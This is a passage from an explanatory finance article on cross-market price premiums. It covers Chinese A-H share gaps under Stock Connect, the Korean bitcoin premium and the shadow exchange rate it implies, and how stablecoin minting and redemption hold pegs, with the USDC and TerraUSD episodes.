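| Feng and colleagues | 107 companies, 2009–2018 | Fall of 24.8% to 47.9% |
| Liu and Tang | 67 companies, 2011–2019 | Rise of 18.4 percentage points |

The first row is from Fan (2016), *Impact of Shanghai-Hong Kong Stock Connect Policy on A-H Share Price Premium*. The units in the other two rows differ. Feng and colleagues' upper figure means that an average premium of 77.6% fell by about 37 percentage points. Liu and Tang report an 18.4% increase, but they measure the premium as a ratio, so this is a rise from, say, 50% to 68.4%.

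Much of the disagreement probably comes from the start date each study uses. Feng and colleagues count the policy as starting in the third quarter of 2014, after the announcement but before the opening. When they move the start to the fourth quarter, the effect becomes small and statistically insignificant. Liu and Tang use a start date after the opening.

Both analyses also control for the calendar year. Because the policy was absent throughout the years before 2014 and present throughout the years after, they can detect its effect only from differences within 2014. Feng and colleagues' 47.9% essentially compares the two halves of that year. Liu and Tang's 18.4 points come from its last weeks, when mainland share prices were rising steeply. The premium quite possibly fell as investors bought H shares in anticipation of the policy, then rose as A shares boomed. This would not fully reconcile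 the two results, since Liu and Tang found no significant reaction to the announcement. Either way, neither figure is good evidence about the effect over several years.

Feng and colleagues' lower estimate, 24.8%, comes from a better design because it compares companies inside and outside Stock Connect at the same time. Of their 107 companies, 28 were outside it for at least part of the period. But eligibility depends on size, trading volume and whether the exchange has flagged the company as troubled, all of which could affect the premium directly. The small comparison group also makes the results less statistically secure. The Shenzhen link had no significant effect, which Feng and colleagues attribute to investors having expected it. Their sample included only 20 Shenzhen companies.

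Liu and Tang's average also combines increases and decreases in the premium. They estimate each company's bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell, and treat a narrow spread as a sign of an efficient market. By their estimates, Stock Connect raised the premium by about 20 points at a company with the average spread of 1.5% and lowered it by about 3 points at one with a spread of 1%. The effect changes sign at a spread of roughly 1.07%.

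### More buyers on both sides

Stock Connect let people buy in both markets but not move shares between them, so the price gap could persist. At the December 2026 prices, a mainland holder of Bank of Communications could sell A shares, buy 20% more H shares with the proceeds, and collect 20% more in dividends before tax. That switch is sensible for a patient investor, but anyone hoping to profit from the prices converging has to wait until they do, as with Royal Dutch and Shell.

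Opening both directions can even widen the gap. In the fuller version of Feng and colleagues' model, foreigners also face a cost when they buy A shares, and Stock Connect reduces both costs, which raises both prices. Suppose r is 5%, there are equal numbers of mainland and foreign investors, and the shares would otherwise trade at the same price. If mainland investors face a cost of 3% and foreigners one of 2%, the premium is 8.7%. If the costs then fall to 2% and zero, the premium rises to 21%, because the cost of buying A shares, which were already more expensive, fell by more. Feng and colleagues expect the premium to narrow in China, because mainland investors far outnumber foreign ones. Whether they are right depends on how much each cost fell, which nobody observes directly.

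The central bank paper reports that the premium index rose from 115.8 to 126.4 after the link opened, while its variance fell significantly. This is compatible with new investors trading against extreme price gaps but not ordinary ones.

A link between Shanghai and London did allow conversion. In June 2019 the broker Huatai Securities sold global depositary receipts in London for 20.50 dollars each, with each receipt representing ten of its A shares. That valued an A share at about 14 yuan, 25% below its price in Shanghai. Holders had to wait 120 days to exchange receipts for A shares. Feng and colleagues show that the gap narrowed as the date approached, reaching 8.1% on Friday 18 October, the first day of conversion. When the converted shares could be sold in Shanghai on the Monday, the A-share price dropped sharply and the gap fell to near zero, where it stayed.

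Huatai's price gap closed even though mainland capital controls stayed in force, because a buyer in London could now convert receipts into shares and sell them in Shanghai. Huatai is only one company, and the number of receipts limited how much anyone could convert.

### The reversal of 2026

For years, a simple explanation for the premium was that mainland investors overpay. Then more large mainland companies began to list in Hong Kong. CATL's H-share offering was the world's largest stock market listing of 2025, and 38 more companies that already had A shares listed in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025.

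At several of them, the H share came to cost more than the A share. *全球资本重构中国核心资产定价逻辑 硬科技H股对A股溢价频现* (2026), in the Shanghai financial daily 上海证券报, counts seven such companies on 5 June 2026. The largest A-share discounts it lists were at CATL and two chip companies, Montage and GigaDevice. The table below gives all the figures as A-share premiums, so a negative number means the H share cost more.

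| Company | 5 June | 9 October | 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATL | −34.9% | −22.7% | −19.9% |
| Montage | −25.4% | −12.4% | Not among the ten lowest |
| GigaDevice | −22.4% | Below zero | 8.7% |

In June, CATL's H share cost about 53% more than its A share. By December, only CATL, the drug-services company WuXi AppTec and China Merchants Bank still had H shares that cost more than their A shares. The tenth-lowest premium in the December table was 20.45%, so Montage's A share had apparently gone from a discount to a premium of more than 20% in under two months.

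Huang Lichong, president of Huisheng International Capital, told the Shanghai paper that the buyers included long-term foreign funds, overseas technology funds, mainland investors using Stock Connect, and short-term traders. Montage's February flotation had attracted international orders for more than 37 times the shares on offer. According to 证券时报, the broker Huachuang Securities holds that H shares are most likely to cost more than A shares when the company is large, foreigners own a lot of it, and few H shares are available to trade.

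Factors that can only raise the A-H premium cannot explain why CATL's H shares traded above its A shares. Dividend tax makes H shares less attractive to mainland investors, and controls on outgoing money limit demand for them, so neither can make the premium negative, though both may account for part of it at other companies. Restrictions on short selling A shares cannot have caused the reversal either, since the expensive shares were in Hong Kong, where short selling is easier. An arbitrageur who sold CATL's H shares short early in the second quarter would have faced losses as the gap widened, and would have had no conversion date to wait for.

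Market-wide factors such as the dollar, the yuan and capital controls can shift the average premium, but they were the same for every company on 1 December, when premiums ranged from −19.9% to 1,352%. Differences between companies must produce that spread. Poor information could be part of it, because the companies with expensive H shares tend to be large and well known abroad. But better information should at most remove foreigners' reason for paying less, and does not explain why they would pay 53% more for the same claim.

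The explanation that best fits the evidence is that separate groups of investors set the two prices, and that a shortage of tradable shares magnifies the differences between them. It is less tidy than the theory that A shares are overpriced, and it predicts little unless one knows which investors want which share, but it can explain a premium on either share. When the nickel company Lygend Resources, already listed in Hong Kong, added A shares on 30 September 2026, the newly listed shares tripled on the first day and closed at more than three times the price of its H shares. Liu and Tang found that relative float had no significant effect, which is a reason for caution, although their sample ended in 2019, before most of these listings.

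Mainland investors' growing role in Hong Kong has not brought the prices together so far. Their share of Hong Kong turnover rose from 18.3% in 2024 to 24.2% in 2025. By 30 November 2026 it had reached 30%, and they held about 13% of tradable Hong Kong shares by value, according to investment bank CICC's figures in 朱 (2026), *A+H上市持续扩容 港股市场结构性投资机会凸显*. The premium index nevertheless rose almost 20 points between February and late October.

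## The bitcoin premium in South Korea

A bitcoin bought in the United States is identical to one sold in Seoul, whereas investors cannot convert a Chinese company's H shares into A shares. Bitcoin is a digital currency recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that computers around the world keep jointly, and its owner can usually send it abroad within hours. Even so, in January 2018 it cost over 50% more in South Korea than in the United States. Traders call this gap the kimchi premium and measure it like the A-H premium, by converting both prices into one currency.

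If a bitcoin costs 10,000 dollars abroad and a dollar costs 1,100 won, the same bitcoin should cost 11 million won in Korea. If it costs 14 million, the premium is 27.3%.

### Getting the money out

At those prices, an arbitrageur would do the following:

1. Buy a bitcoin on an American exchange for 10,000 dollars.
2. Transfer it to an account at a Korean exchange.
3. Sell it for 14 million won.
4. Convert the won into 12,727 dollars and send them abroad, ready to buy the next bitcoin.

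The profit is 2,727 dollars before fees.

The transfer between exchanges can take hours. Miners, the operators who maintain the ledger, must first add it to a block of transactions. *Bitcoin Microstructure and the Kimchi Premium* (Choi, Lehar and Stauffer, 2019) reports that the median wait for this averaged 11 minutes between 2016 and early 2018, but that exchanges took much longer to release the coins. When the newspaper Chosun Ilbo transferred bitcoin from the American exchange Coinbase to the Korean exchange Bithumb on 26 December 2017, it took nine hours. The price could fall during the transfer, and the trader could not guard against that by selling bitcoin short in Korea. But the premium was about 28% that day, so the Korean price would have had to fall by about 22% before the coins arrived to wipe out the gap.

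Sending the money out was harder. Choi and colleagues report that, from July 2017, the rules let an individual send up to 3,000 dollars per transfer, 20,000 a year through any one financial institution, and 50,000 a year in total. An individual could spend up to another 10,000 dollars abroad on a Korean credit card, but the law treated bitcoin bought this way as imported goods, so the buyer owed customs duty. Korean lawyers weren't sure whether sending bitcoin itself across the border counted as moving capital or as trading goods, so a trader also risked a later investigation.

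Foreigners needed a Korean bank account and a Korean mobile number to open an account at a Korean exchange, and visitors could hardly ever get these. Some foreigners advertised on internet forums for Korean partners, and one proposed completing the trade in person at an airport.

These limits are a wedge on only one part of the trade, and unlike a fee, they don't cap the premium. If Korea had taxed outgoing money at 5%, a premium much above 5% would have attracted anyone with capital. Under a quota, traders face only modest charges and some paperwork until they use up the year's allowance. After that, they can't legally send more money until January, whatever the premium.

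A quota also gives traders a reason to wait. A trader with an allowance of 50,000 dollars earns about 2,400 dollars by using it at a premium of 5%, and about 14,300 at 40%. Choi and colleagues model the allowance as something a trader can use only once, and conclude that traders will wait until the premium is high, especially when it is volatile. The model predicts that many coins should enter Korea when the premium is near its peaks, and very few when it is small. They did not have enough data to test this.

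### The winter of 2017–18

*Trading and arbitrage in cryptocurrency markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2020) is the broadest study of the period, covering individual trades from 34 exchanges in 19 countries. Prices on exchanges in the same country typically differed by no more than 1% on average. The gaps between countries were much larger and could last for days or weeks. South Korea's premium reached about 40% for several days between December 2017 and February 2018, and Makarov and Schoar estimate that arbitrageurs missed at least 2 billion dollars of potential profit during those months.

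At 14,300 dollars for each full allowance, earning that much would have taken about 140,000 people. But Makarov and Schoar note that, according to industry reports, large institutions should have been able to get around the limits on retail investors, and they find it surprising that the gaps grew so wide. Transaction costs were too small to explain the gaps. They conclude that too little capital was available for arbitrage, and suggest that worries about the safety of the exchanges may have kept some traders away. The danger of an exchange losing its customers' money could not explain why the premium was nearly always positive.

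Makarov and Schoar infer the role of capital controls from how price gaps in different countries moved together. The gaps tended to open and close at the same time in several countries, usually when bitcoin was rising quickly, and the correlation was stronger between two countries with relatively tight controls. Makarov and Schoar suggest that people with poor banks or restricted access to foreign money value bitcoin more, so good news about it raises their demand more than other people's. If so, controls both increase what local buyers will pay and stop arbitrageurs from supplying them.

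### Fees, delays and volatility

Choi and colleagues compared average daily bitcoin prices at the Korean exchange Korbit with dollar prices at Bitstamp from January 2016 to February 2018. The Korean premium averaged 4.73% and peaked at 54.48%. A few months of very high premiums raised the average a lot. In a second sample, which used a wider set of exchanges and also ended in February 2018, the Korean premium had a mean of 2.97% and a median of 1.39%.

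They then tested which frictions were associated with a high premium. Taken individually, bitcoin's short-term volatility accounted for 25% of the daily variation in the premium, the average fee paid to miners for 45%, and the time miners took to confirm a transaction for less than 2%. Each extra minute of confirmation time was associated with a premium 0.27 percentage points higher, but this effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant when the regression also included volatility, fees and trading volume. Senders can pay a higher fee to have their transactions confirmed sooner, so fees and delays partly measure the same congestion.

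The fee result looks too large to be explained by the cost of arbitrage. In the combined regression, a one-dollar rise in the average fee went with a premium about 0.65 percentage points higher, but a dollar is only 0.01% of a 10,000-dollar transfer. It is more likely that high demand for bitcoin raised both fees and the premium.

The comparison with Europe is more convincing. Traders moving bitcoin between Europe and the United States used the same blockchain and paid similar fees, but they could exchange euros for dollars freely. The European premium averaged 0.27% and stayed within about 4% to 4.5% in either direction. Volatility, fees and delays each moved it in the same direction as the Korean premium, but by at most a tenth as much.

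Choi and colleagues also looked at 22 currencies and found higher premiums in countries with tighter controls on outgoing money. The relationship is significant only at the 10% level, and several countries don't fit it:

| Market | Median premium | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.45% | 26.35% |
| Argentina | 9.46% | 19.42% |
| New Zealand | 6.75% | 6.95% |
| Sweden | 5.38% | 5.51% |
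| Great Britain | 3.65% | 3.88% |
| South Korea | 1.39% | 2.97% |
| Euro zone | 0.06% | −0.02% |

Sweden, Britain and New Zealand did not have stricter capital controls than Korea. Trading was thin in some of the markets, which may explain why their prices differed from prices elsewhere. Korea stands out in this table more for how high its premium could rise than for its usual level.

### A shadow exchange rate for the won

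Coins other than bitcoin can also cross the Korean border. If several coins move freely and only the won is controlled, the coins' prices show what a dollar is worth to people who cannot buy one at the official rate.

The bitcoin in the earlier example sells for 10,000 dollars abroad and 14 million won in Korea, so buying it in one place and selling it in the other exchanges money at 1,400 won per dollar. If ether, the coin of the Ethereum network, sells for 500 dollars abroad and 630,000 won in Korea, its rate is 1,260 won per dollar. A trader can then buy a bitcoin abroad for 10,000 dollars, sell it in Korea for 14 million won, spend the won on 22.2 ether, send the ether abroad and sell it for 11,111 dollars. The trader makes an 11% profit before fees without moving any won out of the country.

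As traders repeat this, bitcoin gets cheaper in Korea and ether gets dearer. Write K for a coin's price in won and P for its price in dollars. Ignoring fees, the trade stops paying when

K(bitcoin) ÷ P(bitcoin) = K(ether) ÷ P(ether) = S

where S is a number of won per dollar. The same argument applies to every coin that people can move freely. If E is the official exchange rate, each coin's premium is then

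S ÷ E − 1

which doesn't depend on the coin. Rearranging the first equation shows that the price of bitcoin in ether, K(bitcoin) ÷ K(ether), is also the same in Korea as abroad. A Korean who pays for one coin with another faces world prices, and one who pays in won faces the premium.

S is a shadow exchange rate, the price of a dollar for those who get it through coins. With an official rate of 1,100 won and a shadow rate of 1,400, every coin costs 27.3% more in Korea than abroad. S can be read directly from the won price of a dollar stablecoin, because the stablecoin costs about one dollar abroad. *Stablecoin flows and spillovers to FX markets* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats buying such a coin with local currency as effectively a foreign exchange transaction, and describes the result as a parallel currency market.

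Swapping coins makes the premiums equal, but their size depends on Korean demand for coins and on how much won arbitrageurs can take out of the country. If demand rises and arbitrageurs can take won out freely, they import coins, sell them, and exchange the won for dollars. This holds S down and puts some upward pressure on E. If they can't take the won out, it builds up in their accounts and they soon have no reason to import more coins, so S has to rise until enough Koreans are willing to sell. A bot that made the whole trade in seconds would face the same limit on taking won out.

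The data fit the prediction closely. Choi and colleagues compared four coins from October 2017 to April 2018:

| Coin | Average premium | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 7.2% | −4.5% | 48.7% |
| Ether | 7.6% | −4.4% | 55.0% |
| Litecoin | 7.5% | −4.5% | 52.5% |
| XRP (Ripple) | 7.4% | −4.4% | 53.5% |

Correlations between the premiums were at least 0.986. The average premiums differed by less than half a percentage point, too little to cover the 0.5% to 2% that most exchanges charged. Makarov and Schoar report the same pattern in their data, where price gaps between coins were about ten times smaller than gaps between coins and ordinary money on the same exchanges.

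The bitcoin and ether premiums matched less closely at the extremes. On Choi and colleagues' regression line, an ether premium of 55% corresponded to a bitcoin premium of about 50%. A trader who brought ether into South Korea and took bitcoin out would have made roughly 3%, which is more than the usual fees. Prices were also moving fast at those times, so delays in moving coins probably mattered too.

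Premiums could also become equal with fewer coins crossing the border. Korean traders watched tables of the premium on each coin and took a low premium as a sign that the coin was underpriced. If enough of them bought coins with low premiums and sold coins with high ones, the premiums would converge inside Korea. Equal premiums are therefore good evidence that traders were enforcing the rule, but not of how many coins they moved across the border.

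*Slowed-Down Capital* (Chen and Sarkar, 2022) applies the same idea to China from 2014 to 2016, when Chinese investors did most of the world's bitcoin trading. It credits Pieters (2016) with a method for working out unofficial exchange rates from bitcoin prices. Bitcoin's premium on Chinese exchanges rose when the study's measures suggested that capital controls were constraining investors more. At the same time, the price fell on loosely supervised foreign exchanges relative to other foreign exchanges. That is what one would expect if people were buying bitcoin with yuan and selling it abroad for dollars. Savers accepted a loss on the coin to get their savings out of the country, rather than trading to close a price gap as arbitrageurs would.

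Importers, exporters and banks trade won at the official rate, while a 27% premium reflects demand from the much smaller group of people buying coins. The won would therefore not necessarily fall to the shadow rate of 1,400 if Korea removed its controls.

### Why the premium shrank

When the justice minister proposed banning the exchanges in January 2018, he took the premium as proof that Korean trading was abnormal. Choi and colleagues argue that the government's own capital controls caused the premium, and that it can be explained without irrational traders. Later evidence suggests that neither explanation is enough by itself.

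The research firm Four Pillars, which discloses that it may hold cryptocurrencies, has compared Korean prices with those on large foreign exchanges since 2013. In its data, the premium peaked at 58.6% on 8 January 2018, a week after everyone's annual allowance had reset. The new allowances were evidently too small to matter given so much demand. The premium was above 10% for weeks in April 2021, but only 0.8% when bitcoin reached its record high in October 2025.

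Korean traders had become a much smaller part of the market. Four Pillars compared Korea's bitcoin trading volume with that of four large foreign exchanges and found that Korea's peak share fell from 44.7% in December 2017 to 11.8% in April 2021 and 6.6% in October 2025. Korea still restricted who could trade and how money could leave. Such barriers allow a large price gap but do not create one, so the gap will be small if local demand is similar to demand elsewhere.

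### The discount of 2026

The shadow rate can also fall below the official one. If Koreans lose interest in coins and sell them for won, S drops and the premium turns negative. An arbitrageur then has to reverse the trade by bringing dollars into Korea, exchanging them for won, buying coins and selling them abroad.

Choi and colleagues point out that moving money into Korea is easier than moving it out. A discount should therefore attract arbitrageurs sooner than a premium does, so the band within which prices can drift should extend only slightly below zero but far above it. The table of four coins shows this pattern, with lows of about −4.5% and highs of around 50%.

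The discount became common in 2026, when Four Pillars counted a negative premium on 134 of the first 236 days. *Koreans lose interest in crypto trading* (Lee, 2026) describes investors who preferred shares in AI and chip companies. One of them, an office worker, had planned to bet heavily on bitcoin in the next slump but hesitated when it came. On 5 June a bitcoin cost about 2.5 million won less in Korea than abroad, according to the financial news site 이데일리 (*한국서 비트코인 250만원 더 싸다…코스피에 밀린 코인 '역김치 프리미엄'*, 2026), which attributed the gap to the stock market boom and uncertainty about regulation.

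By August this was the longest discount on record. Even if money can enter Korea easily, only people with Korean accounts could buy bitcoin there and sell it abroad, and a discount of around 1% left little profit after fees and the risk of a price change before the sale. Foreign firms, which might have made the trade for a fraction of a percent, could not take part.

The discount lasted for several days after trading revived. *Global crypto rally sends trading volumes soaring at Korean exchanges* (Jun, 2026) reports that daily volume at Upbit, Korea's largest exchange, was between 300 and 600 billion won in the week before 20 August, then passed 1 trillion won that afternoon. Bitcoin rose 23.6% in the seven days to 23 August, but Four Pillars found that the discount deepened to 1.4%, because Koreans sold bitcoin during the rally and bought other coins. On 26 August, 이데일리's *환율 내리고, 투심 살아나니…'최장'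 코인 역김치 프리미엄 해소* (2026) reported that the premium had turned positive again, and credited better sentiment and a stronger won.

The premium is calculated using the official exchange rate, so a move in the won can change it. With a shadow rate of 1,425 won and an official rate of 1,445, coins trade at a discount of 1.4%. If the won strengthens to 1,410 per dollar and the shadow rate stays the same, they trade at a premium of 1.1%. A currency move can therefore turn a discount into a premium without any rush by Koreans to buy coins.

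### Stablecoin demand and the won

If won cannot easily leave South Korea, a surge in Korean demand for dollar stablecoins should raise their premium but have little effect on the official exchange rate. Jihyun Kim and Sangheum Cho of the Bank of Korea tested this in a study published on 3 September 2026. The study covers 30 currencies since 2022, according to Central Banking's *BoK finds market infrastructure rules affect stablecoin and FX moves*.

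Kim and Cho used internet searches for bitcoin as a sign of demand, and Financial News' *The Easier It Is to Buy Stablecoins* (2026) gives the results for a rise of one standard deviation:

| Country | Change in stablecoin premium | Change in the dollar's price in local currency |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +0.11 percentage points | +0.12% |
| South Korea | +0.85 percentage points | Not statistically significant |

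Brazilians can pay in reais on Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. When they want more stablecoins, a professional trader sells them the coins for reais. The trader then holds reais but owes dollars, so he or she buys dollars on the currency market to remove the exchange-rate risk, which weakens the real. Hardly any traders do this in Korea, because the rules restrict companies and foreigners from trading on the exchanges, so the extra demand keeps the local price of the coins high.

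A standard deviation of searches may not represent the same amount of buying in both countries, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. An insignificant result also does not prove that the won did not move at all. But the demand showed up in different places in the two countries, as the shadow-rate argument predicts. Across the currencies studied, the premium fell by 0.33 to 0.38 points when Binance began to accept a currency, while that currency's exchange rate became more sensitive to stablecoin demand. Linking the two markets narrowed the price gap but also let disturbances reach the larger market.

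Korea's stablecoin premium averaged 1.67%, close to Ukraine's 1.86% and South Africa's 1.80%. In 홍 (2026), *법인·외국인 국내 가상자산 시장 참여 늘면 환율 영향 가능성*, Kim told the news site iNews24 that the premium is high because nobody supplies coins when demand rises. Kim does not attribute it to capital controls, since Korea does not score high on indices of them. This explanation is compatible with Choi and colleagues', because the trade needs someone who can both trade coins in Korea and move money abroad. Individuals may trade coins but can send little money abroad, while companies and foreign institutions can move money far more easily but could not trade coins in Korea. These restrictions may also be why the large institutions that Makarov and Schoar discuss never entered the trade.

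The restrictions on companies may be ending. In March 2026 the financial regulator reaffirmed a decision to let companies put up to 5% of their capital into cryptocurrencies through Korean exchanges, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But in September, Korean press coverage of the study still described companies' access as restricted. Cho expects stablecoins and the won to become more closely linked as companies and foreigners enter the market.

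### Outflows and the rules of December 2026

People can still send coins abroad despite South Korea's limits on sending won. In June 2026, customers of the five Korean exchanges transferred stablecoins worth 2.76 trillion won to exchanges overseas and brought back 2.2 trillion, a net outflow of 560.3 billion won. *Rising stablecoin outflows raise investor protection, FX concerns* (Jun, 2026) reports these figures from Korea's financial supervisor. The net outflow for the second quarter was 1.69 trillion won, at a time when Koreans were selling more foreign shares than they bought.

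Coins were cheaper in Korea than abroad for much of that period, so arbitrage would have produced an outflow too. Jun cites market watchers who give another reason for the outflow: foreign exchanges offer futures and highly leveraged products that Korea bans. The flow figures alone can't distinguish these explanations because they cover coins but not the money that came back through banks. An arbitrageur would bring the proceeds home to repeat the trade, while a futures speculator would leave them abroad.

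Some of the traffic is illegal. The share of illegal foreign exchange transactions that involved cryptocurrencies rose from 3% in 2020 to 52% in what appears to be 2024, according to Korean customs figures that Bloomingbit cites.

Revised foreign exchange rules came into force on 3 December 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *Gov't tightens oversight of cross-border crypto transfers under new FX rules* (2026), platforms that handle cross-border cryptocurrency transfers must have suitable systems and staff and register with the finance ministry. They must also report the details of transfers to the Bank of Korea, which passes them to the tax and customs authorities. So far 26 platforms have registered. The reporting duty makes it riskier to use coins to get round the limits on moving money, though it does not itself cap how many coins a person may move. If the added risk deters people who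 were closing price gaps this way, the gaps could widen.

Five days later the premium was at its highest of the year, according to *비트코인 급락에 줍줍나선 개미…김치프리미엄 연중 최고* (김, 2026). The Busan newspaper links this to small investors buying after bitcoin's price plunged. Average daily turnover at the four main Korean exchanges was 2.3 times its level before the fall. Premiums in Makarov and Schoar's data opened up when bitcoin was rising fast, but this one opened up after a crash, because Koreans were keener to buy than investors elsewhere.

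## How minting and redemption hold stablecoins to their pegs

Dollar stablecoins cost more in South Korea than abroad because too few traders could bring in new ones when demand rose. Elsewhere, a trader can go to the coin's issuer. The two largest dollar stablecoins are Tether, issued by the company of the same name, and USDC, issued by the American company Circle. Both companies mint and redeem coins at one dollar each, but only for approved customers. Everyone else trades the coins on exchanges at the market price.

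### Trading against the issuer

Suppose a stablecoin trades at 1.01 dollars on an exchange. A trader pays the issuer 1 million dollars, receives a million new coins and sells them for 1.01 million, a profit of 10,000 dollars before costs. The sales push the price down. If the coin trades at 0.99, the trader buys a million coins for 990,000 dollars and redeems them for 1 million. The buying pushes the price up, and the redemption takes the coins out of circulation.

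Unlike the Royal Dutch and Shell trade, stablecoin arbitrage has one fixed price, since the issuer must mint and redeem coins at 1 dollar. The no-trade band therefore runs from 1 dollar minus the cost of redeeming a coin to 1 dollar plus the cost of minting one.

Those costs depend on the issuer's terms. Tether had a minimum transaction of 100,000 dollars and charged 0.1% or 1,000 dollars per redemption, whichever was greater, according to Ma, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage*. On those terms the lower edge of the band depends on how many coins a trader redeems at once:

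| Coins redeemed | Fee | Break-even purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,000 | 99.0 cents |
| 500,000 | $1,000 | 99.8 cents |
| 1 million | $1,000 | 99.9 cents |
| 10 million | $10,000 | 99.9 cents |

When the coin trades at 99 cents, a trader redeeming 100,000 coins makes no profit, while one redeeming a million makes $9,000. Someone with 5,000 coins cannot redeem at any price and has to sell to a larger trader.

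Redemption delays matter mainly because something could go wrong before the trader is paid. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting two days for the money costs less than 0.03 cents a coin. But a trader who sees a 1% chance that the issuer will fail and pay nothing needs a discount of about one cent.

The other condition is being allowed to mint and redeem. Ordinary businesses could register to do this with USDC, while Tether vetted applicants at length and restricted where they could be based.

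### Wider access at Tether

*What Keeps Stablecoins Stable?* (Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj, 2023) uses records of trades between Tether's treasury and private investors to test whether easier access to the treasury steadies Tether's price. It examines two reforms, which *Discussion of Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj* (Rajan, 2022) dates to November 2018 and April 2019. In the first, the treasury became independent of Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange with the same owners. In the second, Tether moved from the Omni blockchain, which added a block of transactions every ten minutes, to Ethereum, which added one every 15 seconds.

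After Tether's move to Ethereum, more investors could trade with the treasury, and the average distance between Tether's price and a dollar fell. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj's 2020 working paper reports a drop from 0.7% to 0.3%.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and the two reforms came only five months apart. Doubts about Tether's reserves also pushed the coin well below a dollar in October 2018, which makes the earlier period look worse. Still, the change is in the direction the band implies. A trader whose transfer takes seconds instead of many minutes runs less risk that the price gap will close before the transfer arrives, and so can act on a smaller gap.

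Even with better access, Tether traded more than 1% above a dollar in March 2020, when investors fled to it from other cryptocurrencies.

### Six redeemers a month

Exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on stock exchanges, have a similar mechanism, but only firms approved in advance may create and redeem the shares. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj write that Tether has no such approved group. Ma and colleagues describe a coin that most people cannot redeem. Whatever the formal rules were, few traders used the right. Ma and colleagues collected every minting and redemption of six dollar stablecoins from public blockchains, and their main results, for Ethereum, show how differently the two largest worked:

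| | Tether | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Traders redeeming in an average month | 6 | 521 |
| Largest trader's share of redemptions | 66% | 45% |
| Redemptions in an average month | $577 million | $2,976 million |
| Median discount when below a dollar | 0.11% | Under 0.01% |
| Average discount when below a dollar | 0.54% | 0.01% |

The true number of redeemers may be even lower, since one firm can use several blockchain addresses and Ma and colleagues could not always tell which addresses belonged to the same firm. Tether had 1.5 to 2 times as many coins outstanding as USDC, yet its customers redeemed about a fifth as much as USDC's customers did.

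Tether's median discount is almost the same as its 0.1% fee. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if large redeemers usually stopped buying once the discount shrank to the fee. The average discount is five times the median, so on some days it was much larger than the fee.

Among the six coins, those with fewer traders minting and redeeming them strayed further from a dollar. This is a small sample, however. Tether also held riskier and less liquid reserves than USDC, so part of its discount could reflect doubts about the reserves rather than a shortage of arbitrageurs.

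### A tighter price and a greater risk of runs

Ma and colleagues argue that issuers admit few redeemers, even though more would steady the price, because easy redemption also makes it easier for holders to run. Issuers promise to pay a dollar immediately, but they can sell some of their assets quickly only at a loss, and that loss falls on the holders who have not yet sold.

An issuer might have 100 coins outstanding and 100 dollars' worth of assets that would fetch only 90% of their value in a quick sale. If holders of 50 coins sell to arbitrageurs, who redeem them all for a dollar each, the issuer must sell 55.6 dollars' worth of assets to raise 50 dollars. That leaves 44.4 dollars in assets for the other 50 coins, or 89 cents each.

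Whether a holder should join the sellers depends on the price in the market. In Ma and colleagues' model, an arbitrageur who handles z coins bears a cost of z²/(2χ), where χ is the arbitrageur's capacity, so each extra coin is more expensive to handle than the last. If n arbitrageurs take the price as given and expect to receive a full dollar, a simplified version of the model gives a price of

p = 1 − λ/(nχ)

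where λ is the fraction of coins that holders sell. With half the coins for sale and nχ equal to 20, the price is 97.5 cents. That beats the 89 cents left for those who stay, so everyone wants to sell. With a tenth as many arbitrageurs, nχ is 2 and the price is 75 cents. A holder who expects 89 cents by waiting is better off not selling, and the run may never start.

The full model also includes the benefit of holding a coin for longer and the risk that the reserves lose their value. Ma and colleagues fitted it to data from September 2021. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the estimated probability of a run was 2.50% for Tether and 2.13% for USDC. The estimates are close because Tether held less liquid assets while USDC had more competitive arbitrage, and both raise the risk of a run. Ma and colleagues regard the figures as lower bounds because they rely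 on the issuers' own descriptions of their reserves.

The trade-off disappears if the issuer can sell all its assets at full value, because early sellers then take nothing from other holders. In September 2021 Circle reported that USDC's reserves were entirely in deposits, but these could still lose value because they were far above the 250,000 dollars that American deposit insurance covers. Circle turned out to be a very large depositor at Silicon Valley Bank.

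### USDC's weekend in March 2023

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, 10 March 2023. That night Circle disclosed that 3.3 billion dollars of USDC's roughly 40 billion in reserves were still there. Banks were shut until Monday, so Circle could not redeem USDC for dollars as usual, and the exchange Coinbase suspended its one-for-one conversion of USDC into dollars. People could still sell USDC on exchanges around the clock, and on Saturday its price fell to about 88 cents.

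Losing the entire deposit would have cost holders about 8 cents a coin, leaving each coin backed by about 92 cents. The price fell below that, either because people feared for Circle's other banks or because holders needed cash before Monday and few buyers were willing to wait. A trader who bought at 88 cents and redeemed at par would have made 13.6% in two days, but on Saturday nobody could be sure of that redemption.

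On Sunday evening, US authorities announced that all of the bank's depositors could access their money the next morning. USDC was back above 99 cents by Monday, when redemptions resumed.

USDC normally had hundreds of redeemers, but their number made no difference over the weekend because they all depended on the same banks to deliver the dollars. The episode also illustrates Ma and colleagues' distinction between the price on an exchange and what the issuer pays. Holders who sold on Saturday lost 12 cents a coin, while those who waited and redeemed lost nothing.

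### TerraUSD paid out a collapsing token

TerraUSD also had a redemption mechanism, and it kept working for much of the coin's collapse in May 2022. It paid in Luna, another token on the same blockchain, rather than in dollars. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna.

While Luna held its value, this worked like ordinary redemption. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, exchange it for a dollar's worth of Luna and sell the Luna. In early May, when Luna traded at about 80 dollars, redeeming a billion TerraUSD would have added 12.5 million new Luna to the about 350 million in existence.

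Redeeming a billion TerraUSD creates a billion Luna when Luna trades at 1 dollar, and 10 billion when it trades at 10 cents. Each wave of sales lowered Luna's price, so the system had to create more Luna for each TerraUSD redeemed in the next wave. Arbitrageurs profited only if they sold their Luna before its price fell further, and their selling contributed to the fall. The system also charged a spread that widened as redemptions accelerated. This slowed redemptions, but it also meant that TerraUSD could fall further below a dollar before arbitrage became profitable, just when holders wanted to sell.

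Within about a week there were more than 6 trillion Luna, each worth a small fraction of a cent. TerraUSD fell below 20 cents and never recovered.
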